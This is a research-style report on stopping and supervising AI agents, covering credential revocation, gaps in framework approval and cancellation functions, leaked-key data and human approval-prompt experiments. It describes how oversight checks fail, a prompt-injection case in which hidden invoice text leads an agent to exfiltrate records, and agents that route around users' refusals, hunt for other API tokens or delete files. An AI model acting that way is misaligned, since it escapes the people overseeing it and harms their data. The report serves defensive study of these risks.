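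Even receipts from every gateway don't prove that a revocation is complete, because a call may have gone through before a gateway began to refuse. The researchers compared three rules on eight scripted cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. A rule that counted a revocation as complete once it was stored was wrong in seven cases, and a rule that relied on gateway receipts was wrong in five. A rule that also checked the affected files and databases was right in all eight. The researchers chose the cases, so the error counts show what each rule overlooks but don't measure how often it would fail in practice.

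Even the strictest rule covers only the gateways, calls and period that the firm specified in advance. The researchers used their own gateways in the experiment, but they found the same gap with Open Policy Agent, a widely used program for enforcing access rules, so the problem isn't specific to their code.

### Stop functions in six agent frameworks

Most people who want to stop an agent will start with the buttons in its own software. Developers usually build agents with a framework, a library that runs the agent's tools and may provide functions for approval, cancellation and timeouts. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether these functions in six open-source frameworks give four guarantees that a user would reasonably expect:

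- No action that needs approval runs between the pause and the person's decision.
- A rejected action never runs.
- Each action runs at most once, even if the agent pauses and resumes.
- Once the user sees that a run has been cancelled or has timed out, no further action takes effect.

The frameworks don't state these guarantees explicitly. Khan infers them from the functions' names, the documentation and advice to developers. He describes the failures as a mismatch with expectations and leaves it to the maintainers to say which are bugs.

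Khan wrote the smallest program that could show each failure, without using a language model. Each tool wrote to a log at the moment its action would have taken effect, and he decided beforehand what would count as a failure. Every result was the same in at least three separate environments.

| Framework | Action ran during an approval pause | Action repeated after resuming | Action ran after cancellation | Action ran after a timeout |
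|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before execution | Not tested | Yes | The timeout error appeared only after the action had run |
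| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All five frameworks that offer approval before execution failed the approval test. They can run several tools in parallel, but a request for approval pauses only its own branch. The invoice agent might ask the finance manager to approve a payment on one branch while another branch emails the supplier that the money is on its way. The email goes out while she is still reading the request, and rejecting the payment doesn't recall it.

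Khan also generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows to find out which actions take effect while a workflow is paused for approval. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval request took effect during the pause. None of the 363 actions placed after the request did, nor did any of the 331 on parallel branches that were due in later steps. If a developer puts the payment directly after the approval request, it therefore does not take effect during the pause.

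According to its documentation, LangGraph reruns a paused step from the beginning after an approval, so anything the step did before asking for approval happens again. Three other frameworks avoid this by saving completed work.

Whether a tool can be cancelled depends on how the developer wrote it. Python can interrupt a tool that regularly hands back control, but not one running on a separate thread, so that tool finishes its work after the user has seen the run end. OpenAI's framework doesn't allow a timeout on a tool that it can't interrupt. This is a good design because the developer learns about the limitation while building the agent rather than during an emergency.

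Developers sometimes recommend Temporal, a workflow engine that records each completed step, as a more reliable foundation. In Khan's tests, it prevented repeated actions, but a parallel action still ran while the workflow was waiting for approval. Temporal's documentation does not imply that such an action would wait.

### How often the approval gap matters

Khan then let four language models choose the tool calls, running each 300 times across three tasks in LangGraph. An action that should have waited took effect during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs, or about 18%. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 70B for 56 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26, while DeepSeek's model had none.

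Khan's program put the approval request and the consequential action on parallel branches, so an action leaked every time a model requested it in the same turn as a harmless lookup. The 18% figure therefore measures how often the models grouped their calls this way, on tasks selected because they tend to produce such groups. Newer models may group their calls differently.

The pattern was much rarer on ordinary tasks. Khan examined 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude called tools on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks that other researchers had written for a shop and an airline. In 71 of those turns, the calls included an action that would need approval, and none of the 71 also included a harmless lookup. With so few turns, the true rate could still be as high as about 4%.

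GPT-4o requested two or more changes at once in 9 of its 52 groups, while Claude never did. Requesting changes together could be worse, because approving one doesn't hold back the others. How often this happens seems to depend a good deal on the task. On five tasks that Khan chose because each required two separate changes, such as deploying software and notifying a team, GPT-4o requested both together in all 500 runs. Tasks with several changes aren't unusual, since τ-bench's own solutions need at least two in 45 of 115 shop tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks. A firm whose agent both pays suppliers and emails them should expect to encounter the problem sooner than a firm whose agent makes one change at a time.

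### A gate outside the framework

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that every tool must consult before acting. The tool submits the action with one identifier for the run and another for the action. The action's identifier stays the same if the framework repeats the action. SoundGate releases the action, holds it for approval or refuses it. It refuses any action that a person has rejected, that it has released before, or that comes from a cancelled run. The framework may still run its branches in the wrong order, but a tool that waits for a release can't act on that mistake.

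With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked an action. Khan also ran 20 τ-bench tasks with the gate set to approve everything. The gate let through all 20 changes the agent made and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each. At that rate, it would add about a third of a second in total to the invoice agent's 300 calls a day. In load tests, a version that saves its decisions to disk before replying typically took 7 to 11 milliseconds, still negligible compared with the time a person takes to approve a payment.

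The protection depends on every action passing through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect a tool, that tool can act unchecked. Khan tested operating-system rules that block a tool's network connections to anything except the gate, so that a forgotten tool fails visibly instead. Tools that act by writing to shared files or memory need further rules.

Custody of the credentials can also enforce the condition. If a credential broker behind the gate holds the only key to the accounting system, a forgotten tool has no credential to log in with.

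Like a broker, the gate stops the agent's work when it is down. It also can't recall an action that it has already released.

### From a proof to a deployed system

Khan checked SoundGate's decision rules with several formal methods and found two faults that ordinary tests had missed. Randomized testing showed that the gate could release a held action twice. An exhaustive search of a small model then showed that a late rejection could leave an action recorded as both released and rejected. He fixed both faults, then compared the model with the actual program over 12 million random operations and found no difference. This is good evidence that the gate follows its rules, but not that a particular firm has connected all its tools to it.

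Small test programs are better at revealing failures than at ruling them out. If an email goes out during a pause in even one test, the tested version doesn't guarantee a full stop. A test without failures shows much less. LangGraph, for example, can cancel a tool in one form but fail to stop the same tool when it runs on a separate thread. The "no" entries in the table of frameworks are therefore weaker evidence than the "yes" entries, and a new release could change either.

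Khan found 13 user reports of such failures in the public issue trackers of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex, including one about a LlamaIndex workflow that ran to completion after its user cancelled it. None describes an action taking effect while someone was deciding whether to approve it, perhaps because the person would seldom notice.

According to Khan, LangGraph's maintainers merged a fix for single approval requests and closed three related bugs in January 2026, but their own issue about several simultaneous requests was still open in July. Khan also reported that a crash at the wrong moment can make LangGraph repeat an action. Other developers reproduced the fault, and three proposed fixes followed.

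LangGraph's approval function appears to leave parallel branches running by design. An answer on LangChain's forum, *Interrupt parallel branch execution*, explains that the function pauses a run so that it can resume, and that the code exempts this pause from cancelling parallel branches. Raising an ordinary error does cancel them, so a developer could use one as an emergency stop, but the error abandons the step instead of holding it for a decision. Khan's cancellation tests also suggest that a tool on a separate thread would finish its work anyway.

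## Field data on leaked, unrevoked and lost keys

Khan's tests begin after a user has decided to stop an agent. When a key leaks, its owner may never make that decision, either because nobody noticed the leak or because people are afraid to interrupt work that depends on the key. Researchers can measure how often leaked keys stay active by searching public files for them and testing whether they still work.

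### What the scans count

GitGuardian, a company that sells software for finding leaked credentials, searches public commits (saved sets of changes to a project's files) on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counts 28.65 million new secrets in public commits during 2025, including passwords, API keys, tokens and private keys. The total was 34% higher than in 2024 because developers published 43% more commits. The number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%.

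The count also depends on the company's software. Some keys have a recognizable format, but others look like any random string, so the company uses a machine-learning filter to estimate which ones are real. GitGuardian originally counted 23.8 million secrets for 2024. A 34% rise to 28.65 million implies a 2024 count of about 21.4 million, presumably because the company had since rescanned earlier years with a stricter filter. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) calls the original figure "a vendor measurement, not a census" and notes that finding a secret doesn't establish that it worked.

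Some of these secrets clearly belong to agents. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files, which specify the tools an agent's software connects to and often how to log in to them. It confirmed that 2,117 of the secrets (8.8%) worked. Setup instructions for several popular MCP servers have users put a key directly in this file, and some users then publish the file with the rest of their project.

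### How researchers test a key

Researchers usually test whether a leaked key still works by sending the service a harmless request. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) tested AWS keys with a request that returns only the account's identifier, and counted a key as valid if AWS accepted the request. They searched the pages of about 10 million websites and found some 2 million strings that looked like credentials for 14 services, of which only 1,748 worked.

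Most of the other strings had never been credentials. About 98% of the candidates matched a loose pattern for GitHub tokens, which also fits many identifiers websites use for other purposes. Patterns for other services were much more reliable. Of 654 apparent keys for the payment company Stripe, 42% worked, and owners had probably revoked or replaced many of the rest.

A failed test doesn't prove that a secret is harmless. For example, researchers may have no way to test a password for a database on a private network. GitGuardian lists 1.3 million secrets that it can't test and rates about 17,000 of them as critical. But it also estimates that about 10% of working secrets, such as those for test systems, could do little damage.

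A working key can also give access to much more than its owner expects. Demir and colleagues found 119 working GitHub tokens on websites. Together, the tokens gave access to 9,720 code repositories, and a single token gave access to 3,496.

### Leaks from agent tools

In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people add to an agent. They sampled 17,022 skills from a marketplace of about 170,000 and ran the suspicious ones in isolation with traceable fake credentials. About 3% of the sample (520 skills) leaked credentials. Of these, 437 did so through carelessness and 83 were malicious.

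A secret was written into the files of 107 of the skills, but more of them, 352, printed sensitive information while running. Programmers often have code print information so they can check their work. Agent software typically passes printed text to the language model, so a key can end up in the conversation, where its owner is unlikely to look for copies.

*What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) reports a broader scan of 10,655 MCP servers, which found a risk of leaking private information in 12.4% of them. Credentials were the most common kind of private information in the servers' code. The researchers looked for ways data could escape, so the percentage doesn't measure how many servers had leaked anything.

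Estimates of how many MCP servers use permanent keys depend on which servers researchers examine. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers in which 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens and 8.5% used OAuth. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) contacted 7,973 running remote servers and found that 29% used fixed tokens or keys, 30% used OAuth, and 41% let anyone use their tools without a credential. The owner of a server that requires no credential has none to revoke, so to cut off one agent, the owner must add a login or block the agent some other way.

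### Do coding assistants cause leaks?

GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2% of commits from 2025 that named Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a co-author, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. This doesn't by itself show that Claude Code caused the extra leaks, because its commits were about twice as long for much of the year, which left more room for a secret. People who use an assistant may also be less experienced or may be building software that connects to more services. GitGuardian stresses that a person still decides what to accept and publish.

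The difference had also disappeared by the end of the year. Commits made with Claude Code contained 31 secrets per thousand at their August peak and 13 per thousand in December, about the same as commits by people alone. Better models may have helped, but the two kinds of commits had also become more similar in length. GitGuardian must have calculated the annual and monthly figures differently, because the annual average of 3.2% is higher than the monthly peak of 3.1%. The exact size of the gap is therefore uncertain.

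Data from better-known projects suggest the opposite. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from five coding agents and from people. Patterns resembling hardcoded credentials appeared in 0.9% of the agents' requests and 2.2% of the human ones. Claude Code's rate was 3.3%, but that was only about eight of 241 requests, and its typical request was more than nine times as long as a person's. Kraishan did not test whether any of the apparent credentials worked.

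Chen and colleagues report that 72% of the skills with hardcoded secrets showed signs of AI assistance in their development history. They don't give the share for skills without such secrets, which could be just as high, so the figure doesn't show whether AI makes leaks more likely. Researchers could test this by giving developers the same tasks, providing an AI assistant to a randomly chosen half, and counting the secrets each group publishes.

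### How long leaked keys keep working

GitGuardian's best-known finding is that over 64% of the secrets it confirmed as working in 2022 still worked in January 2026. The company sometimes shortens this to 64% of secrets "leaked in 2022", a much larger group that includes unconfirmed secrets. If it had found 1,000 apparent secrets that year and confirmed 100, the figure would represent about 64 secrets, not 640. GitGuardian does not say how many secrets it retested.

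Nearly 70% of the same group of keys still worked in January 2025, so owners disabled fewer than one in ten of those working keys over the following year. At that pace, it would take nearly eight more years for half of the keys that still work to be disabled.

University researchers have found delays similar to those reported by a company that sells secret detection and so benefits from alarming figures. Demir and colleagues emailed the owners of the websites where they had found working keys. Within two weeks, the number of keys visible on the sites fell by 50%, but the number that still worked fell by only 26%. After 172 days, 660 of 1,175 keys still worked. Some keys had reappeared on the sites, probably because an automated process published them again.

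For *The File That Contained the Keys Has Been Removed* (2025), El Yadmani, Gadyatskaya and Zhauniarovich searched publicly accessible cloud storage for secrets and reported 160 leaks to the owners. Over five months, owners revoked the secret in 70 cases and did nothing in 65. In the other 25 they only hid the file, which offers no protection against someone who has already copied the key.

Truffle Security, which sells secret-scanning software, published two studies of leaked secrets on code-sharing sites. In *74% of publicly leaked keys are never revoked*, Leon tracked 10,000 working secrets on GitHub in late 2023 and found that 74% still worked after 31 days. That period is too short to show that the keys were never revoked, although most owners who did revoke a key acted within three days. *Leaked and Still Live* reports that 80.9% of about 22,000 secrets on GitLab and Bitbucket still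 worked six months after Truffle Security found them and began notifying people.

| Where the keys were | Number tested | Time before the final check | Still working |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub files, 2023 | 10,000 | 31 days | 74% |
| Cloud storage, 2024 | 160 | Up to 5 months after notification | 56% |
| Websites, 2025–26 | 1,175 | 172 days after notification | 56% |
| GitLab and Bitbucket, 2025–26 | About 22,000 | 6 months | 81% |
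| GitHub commits, 2022 | Not stated | 3 to 4 years | Over 64% |

These percentages don't show a trend over time, because the researchers studied different sites and kinds of keys. They also include keys from unmaintained hobby projects. But in every study, more than half of the keys still worked at the final check, even when someone had told the owners about the leak.

### Why owners leave leaked keys active

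The scans can't show owners' reasons, and few owners explain them. Demir and colleagues notified 1,727 websites and received 70 replies from people, 40 of which explained how the leak happened. Explanations for why owners don't revoke keys therefore come partly from these replies and partly from surveys and researchers' informed guesses.

Sometimes nobody knows who owns a leaked key, because a developer may have left the company or a contractor may have created the key under a personal account. Even the person who leaked it may lack permission to revoke it. Demir and colleagues also found that 58% of the warning emails they sent bounced.

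Owners also may not know which programs depend on the key. El Yadmani and colleagues suggest that this is why some owners hide the file containing a key but leave the key active.

Fear of causing an outage also discourages routine replacement, according to the SANS Institute, a security training organization cited in ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates*. Teams have reason to wait because an outage would happen immediately and everyone would know who caused it, whereas a thief might never use the key. GitGuardian says many teams choose to "do nothing" because it doesn't break anything.

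Removing a key from view doesn't revoke it, though many people think it solves the problem. According to Truffle Security, developers had overwritten the key in 33% of the repositories with live secrets but left the original in the project's history. Others had deleted the repository, which made it harder to work out which key to revoke.

A few owners leave a key public on purpose. One company told Demir and colleagues that its AWS key could only add records to a single data stream, and that it monitored the stream for junk. Leaving the key public is reasonable if its permissions are that narrow, but several other owners were wrong about what their keys allowed. A developer of software for radio transmitters said his key could only read public code, then discovered that it gave full access to his repositories.

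### What organizations say about their own practice

Surveys give a somewhat better impression than scans. *Token Sprawl in the Age of AI* (2026) reports on a survey of 383 security and IT professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. In it, 24% of organizations said they take more than 24 hours to replace or revoke a credential after possible exposure, and over 16% said they don't track the creation of new AI-related identities. Oasis Security, which sells tools for managing such identities, commissioned the survey.

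Most leaked keys in the scans last for months, even though only a quarter of survey respondents reported taking longer than a day. The survey, however, asked security and IT workers about exposures their organizations knew of, while the scans include leaks that nobody noticed and owners with no security staff. Respondents may also have described the procedure they are supposed to follow rather than what happened last time. SC Media's *Firms lack confidence securing non-human identities* reports that 51% in the same survey named unclear ownership and excessive permissions as major problems.

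In a survey of more than 500 security professionals, the SANS Institute (2026) found that only 8% of organizations replace more than three-quarters of their machine credentials every 90 days, while 59% replace fewer than half. On one of its pages, the SANS Institute says that 92% fail to replace "the majority", but this figure seems to include everyone outside the 8%. Since another 15% don't know their rate, about 18% presumably replace between half and three-quarters, which is a majority, so the 92% figure probably overstates the problem. The survey asked about routine replacement, so it doesn't show how quickly these organizations respond to a leak.

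An organization can't revoke an agent's access unless it knows the agent exists. In a separate survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 21% of organizations said they keep a real-time record of their agents, and another 32% said they keep one that isn't real-time. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, a survey of 306 security executives, found that 47% were confident they could identify all their agents. Only 26% said they could revoke a rogue agent's access within minutes, and 5% said they couldn't identify or stop one at all.

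Okta, which sells identity management, presents the survey as evidence that more mature organizations contain rogue agents faster. But it defines "advanced" organizations partly as those with automated, real-time access controls, so this group was bound to do better. The more surprising result is that only half of them said they could revoke access within minutes.

Estimates of how many organizations let agents share accounts also vary. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) puts the figure at 43%, counting shared or generic service accounts, while Okta puts it at 21%, counting shared credentials or service accounts with broad permissions. The first survey let respondents choose several answers, so an organization with one shared account could count toward the 43%. Both figures may be accurate but measure different things.

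### What happened after Heartbleed

Owners were also slow to act in 2014 after the discovery of Heartbleed, a widely publicized flaw in OpenSSL, which many websites used for encryption. The flaw let attackers read parts of a server's memory, sometimes including the private key behind the site's certificate, which browsers use to check that they have reached the real site. Such attacks usually left no trace, so a careful owner had to install the fix, get a new certificate with a new key, and revoke the old certificate.

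Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues (2014) studied the certificates of the million most popular websites in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*. Three weeks after Heartbleed was announced, over 73% of the vulnerable certificates had not been replaced and over 87% had not been revoked. Revocations dropped sharply at weekends, which suggests that people were doing the work by hand. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Li and colleagues (2014) found that 14% of the vulnerable sites that replaced their certificates within a month kept the old private key, which made the replacement useless.

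Compared with an API key, a website's private key usually has few programs that depend on it without its owner's knowledge, so fear of breaking another program probably explains little of the delay after Heartbleed. Manual work and inattention seem enough to keep a compromised key in use.

Revoking a certificate often achieved little anyway, because many browsers didn't reliably check for revocation. Partly for this reason, the industry made certificates expire sooner. The maximum lifetime was five years in 2014, but it fell to 398 days in 2020 and 200 days in March 2026, and will fall to 47 days in March 2029. As with access tokens, half the lifetime remains on average when a key leaks, so cutting the limit from 398 days to 47 shortens the average remaining validity from 199 days to about 24. Owners also have to automate renewal, since few will want to replace every certificate by hand eight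 times a year. But each renewal needs a new key, or a thief can keep using the stolen one.

Issuers can also revoke certificates when owners don't respond. GitGuardian and Google compared a million leaked private keys with public certificate records and found 2,600 certificates that were still valid in September 2025. They sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organizations, and fewer than 10% replied. The researchers then contacted the issuers, who revoked all of the certificates.

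Something similar may happen with API keys on GitHub, which alerts participating services when it finds one of their keys in public code. Truffle Security found that owners or services were about four times as likely to revoke leaked AWS keys on GitHub as on GitLab and Bitbucket. The alerts are a plausible reason, although the sites' users may also differ. A service that revokes a key automatically doesn't need to find the owner, but may interrupt a program the owner had forgotten about.

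### How often people lose cryptocurrency keys

A key is lost when nobody can use it any more. The best evidence on loss comes from Bitcoin, because many of its users hold their own keys and its public ledger shows when coins last moved.

In *The Other Side of the Coin*, Krombholz, Judmayer and colleagues (2016) surveyed 990 Bitcoin users and found that about 22% had lost money through a security breach or their own mistakes. That figure includes theft and comes from volunteers, so it isn't a rate of key loss. It also covers each person's whole time using Bitcoin. If they had used it for three years on average, 22% would be about 8% a year, and if five, about 5%.

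Estimates of lost coins are even less certain. In 2017 the analysis company Chainalysis put the total at between 2.8 and 3.8 million bitcoins, or 17% to 23% of those in existence. It grouped coins by age and activity and estimated how many in each group were lost. But the ledger looks the same whether an owner has lost a key or is waiting for a higher price. In July 2025, for example, someone moved 80,000 bitcoins that had been untouched for 14 years.

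The estimate also depends heavily on a few early owners. Bitcoin's anonymous creator probably holds around a million coins and has never spent them. Counting those coins as lost would raise the estimate by about as much as the gap between Chainalysis's low and high figures. The share of lost coins is also a poor guide to how often people lose keys today, because many early users threw away old computers when their bitcoins were worth almost nothing.

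Bitcoin has no issuer to replace a lost key, and the network accepts a payment only if it is signed with the right key. James Howells, a Welsh IT worker, has spent years trying to search a landfill for a hard drive that he says holds the key to about 8,000 bitcoins. Anyone can see the coins on the public ledger, but even a court that agreed they were his couldn't make the network move them without the key.

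By contrast, the wholesale firm can replace a lost API key for the accounting system without losing its invoices, because the accounting company controls access to the ledger and used the key only to verify who was asking.

### More copies, fewer losses and harder revocation

People usually protect against losing credentials by keeping copies, but they also make many copies unintentionally. GitGuardian analyzed data that attackers had stolen from 6,943 computers, most of which build and test software automatically. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same computer, including settings files and temporary copies. This spread of credentials across more places than their owners track is called credential sprawl.

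If nobody can cancel a key centrally, the owner has to find and destroy every copy. Suppose there are eight copies and a search has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all eight is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. To raise that to 95%, the search would need a 99.4% chance of finding each copy. Even then, the owner couldn't rule out a ninth copy in someone else's hands. With cryptocurrency, the safer response to a leak is to move the coins to a new key before a thief takes them.

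An issuer can cancel all eight copies of an API key at once, but an owner who doesn't know which programs use them may still hesitate to request this. The extra copies also give almost no protection against losing the key, since the firm could have replaced it within minutes.

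## Experiments and usage data on approval prompts

A firm can limit the damage from leaked copies of an agent's credentials by requiring the finance manager to touch her key or co-sign for every large payment. But a hijacked or mistaken agent can keep sending her requests, so the protection depends on how well she judges each one.

An approver's judgement may also get worse with repetition. This approval fatigue resembles the way people learn to click through browser security warnings. Most of the evidence about it in agents comes from programmers, whose coding agents ask before running commands or changing files. A finance manager might do better because a payment request is easier to read than a command, but she would also face a stream of similar, nearly always harmless requests.

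### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Claude Code can ask its user before running most commands, or run in auto mode, in which a second model reviews them instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment comparing the two.

A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, because only the prompt's text had changed.

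The testers rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers did worse in longer sessions, catching about 17% of the commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

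In this experiment, having a person check whatever auto mode let through would have stopped only six more commands. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only about 5% of those it missed, so the commands that got past the model were harder for people to catch too.

The testers had nothing at stake, whereas a developer who sees a command that would delete her own company's database has more reason to stop and may recognize the database's name. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, so the rate in ordinary work could be higher or lower than 13.6%. The artificial setting doesn't explain the decline over a session as easily, although part of the decline may come from people who click quickly, since they reach 50 prompts sooner.

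Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It was about to make auto mode the default, and it says that business customers who use the mode submit about 25% more code changes. A check can reach a high detection rate by blocking too much. Anthropic's earlier test makes this unlikely, since the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, though that test used an older version of the check. A gap of 800 to 6 would probably remain with a different choice of commands, though the exact percentages might change.

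### What approval rates leave out

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) had put the figure at 93%. Such a high rate can't by itself show that many people click without reading, though the company takes it as a sign that they do. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests. Users reject thirty times as many as that reviewer would, perhaps because they have changed their minds or want the work done differently. To measure attention, researchers need to know which requests people should have rejected, which they can learn from the experiment but not from the usage data.

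Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. This suggests that people engage more with one decision about the whole task than with dozens of small ones. But the rejection rates aren't directly comparable, because a plan contains more to disagree with, and someone who rejects one may just prefer another approach.

Many people avoid some or all prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. About 5% allow every command. Another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can run other commands.

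Such a rule is much like a permanent API key. It removes an interruption, probably permits far more than its owner intended, and stays in a settings file until somebody remembers to delete it.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. The comparison also relied on a model to grade the harm and included only flagged sessions from people who had agreed to share their data.

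### Showing people why a request is dangerous

Sometimes even a careful reader can't tell that a request is bad. Suppose the finance manager asks the agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file, which the agent then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, because the problem occurred several steps earlier, when the agent made the file.

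In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of presenting approval requests. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each version. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them malicious, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
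|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement linking the action to the earlier steps | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the auditor example, the linked version would show that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice records and is about to send it to the auditor. The reviewer has to judge whether this is a violation by comparing it with the original instruction, which appears on the same screen.

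Unsafe approvals were about 31 percentage points lower with the linked version than with the plain prompt. The log alone accounts for 22.5 of those points, so most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts.

It is unclear whether linking the facts helps further. People approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the linked version. But each group had only 20 people, who made six of these decisions each, so two people who approved everything could add ten percentage points to their group's rate. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, the researchers estimate that linking reduces unsafe approvals by 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. They also hadn't registered their analysis in advance. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved seven of 30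 unsafe requests with each version.

Half the requests the volunteers saw were also malicious, which would put them on guard. The finance manager might see one malicious request a year, so her error rate with the same screen would probably be higher.

Better evidence also takes longer to read. At 33.2 seconds each, the invoice agent's 300 calls a day would take the finance manager two and three-quarter hours to review, while five large payments would take her less than three minutes. A screen like this therefore suits a small number of important approvals.

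### Rules written in advance

A firm could instead cut the number of requests by having people set rules before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

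One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. For another 44, a model let some actions through and passed the rest to the person. The remaining 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

The people who wrote rules blocked about 40% of the seven extra actions, compared with 60% for those who judged every action and 54% for those with the model. The adjusted difference between the first two groups was 20 points. The difference between the rule writers and those with the model was less certain, and was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

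The rules did little because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and of the 148 extra actions that went ahead, people approved 133 on the spot. No task required private information, so choosing "never" for that category would not have blocked any task, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask" and only ten chose "never". The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they didn't reliably save people time once Yan counted the minutes spent setting them.

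An action outside the task isn't always harmful. Every rule writer who saw a request to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it, which seems sensible. Even excluding that call, rule writers approved about 61% of the extra actions they saw, compared with 32% for people who judged everything. Perhaps setting rules made them feel that they had already been careful, but the experiment can't show this because each person's rules determined which requests they saw. Participants in all three groups felt similarly in control, so a firm can't judge whether its approval system works by how confident its staff feel.

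Yan's automated reviewer referred all seven extra actions to the person every time, but people then approved 46% of them. When a check refers a problem to a tired person, its effectiveness depends on that person's judgment. Claude Code's auto mode usually blocks the action and directs the agent to find a safer way, so a correct detection more often prevents the harm.

### What users say and what they report

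Programmers report reading permission requests more carefully than the experiments would suggest. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approve by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. These were volunteers describing themselves, and they weren't the people in Anthropic's experiment. Still, the 48% figure is hard to reconcile with that experiment's detection rate of 13.6% unless many people overrate their care or careful reading often fails.

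About 77% of respondents said they pay more attention when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 62% said they would never give one access to sensitive data. Time pressure discourages this caution. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeats the point of using an agent to work faster.

Salerno and colleagues also warn against software that learns a user's preferences from past approvals. Someone who clicked "allow" forty times may have been tired or in a hurry, and if the software treats those clicks as considered choices, it would turn careless approvals into lasting preferences.

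Refusing a request doesn't always stop an agent either. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued another way, and he couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his refusals. This matters for custody because the agent may use a different credential when it changes approach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that met a login error and started searching settings files for other API tokens.

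In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, and others from forums, social media, blogs and a database of security flaws. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 a demonstrated attack and 83 a weakness with no demonstrated impact. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its work.

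Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. The loss was permanent in 40% of the cases where the researchers could tell whether anyone recovered the files.

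These counts can't show how often prompts fail, because people post when an agent wipes their files but seldom when a prompt helps them stop it. The reports show that people are harmed both by switching prompts off and by answering prompts they can't understand, so telling users to leave the prompts on would not be enough.

### Twenty-five dangerous requests a year

Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 1,000 is dangerous. Someone who answers 100 prompts a day for 250 working days sees 25,000 requests, 25 of them dangerous. At the rates in Anthropic's experiment, that person would approve about 22 of the dangerous requests, while the automated check would let through about three.

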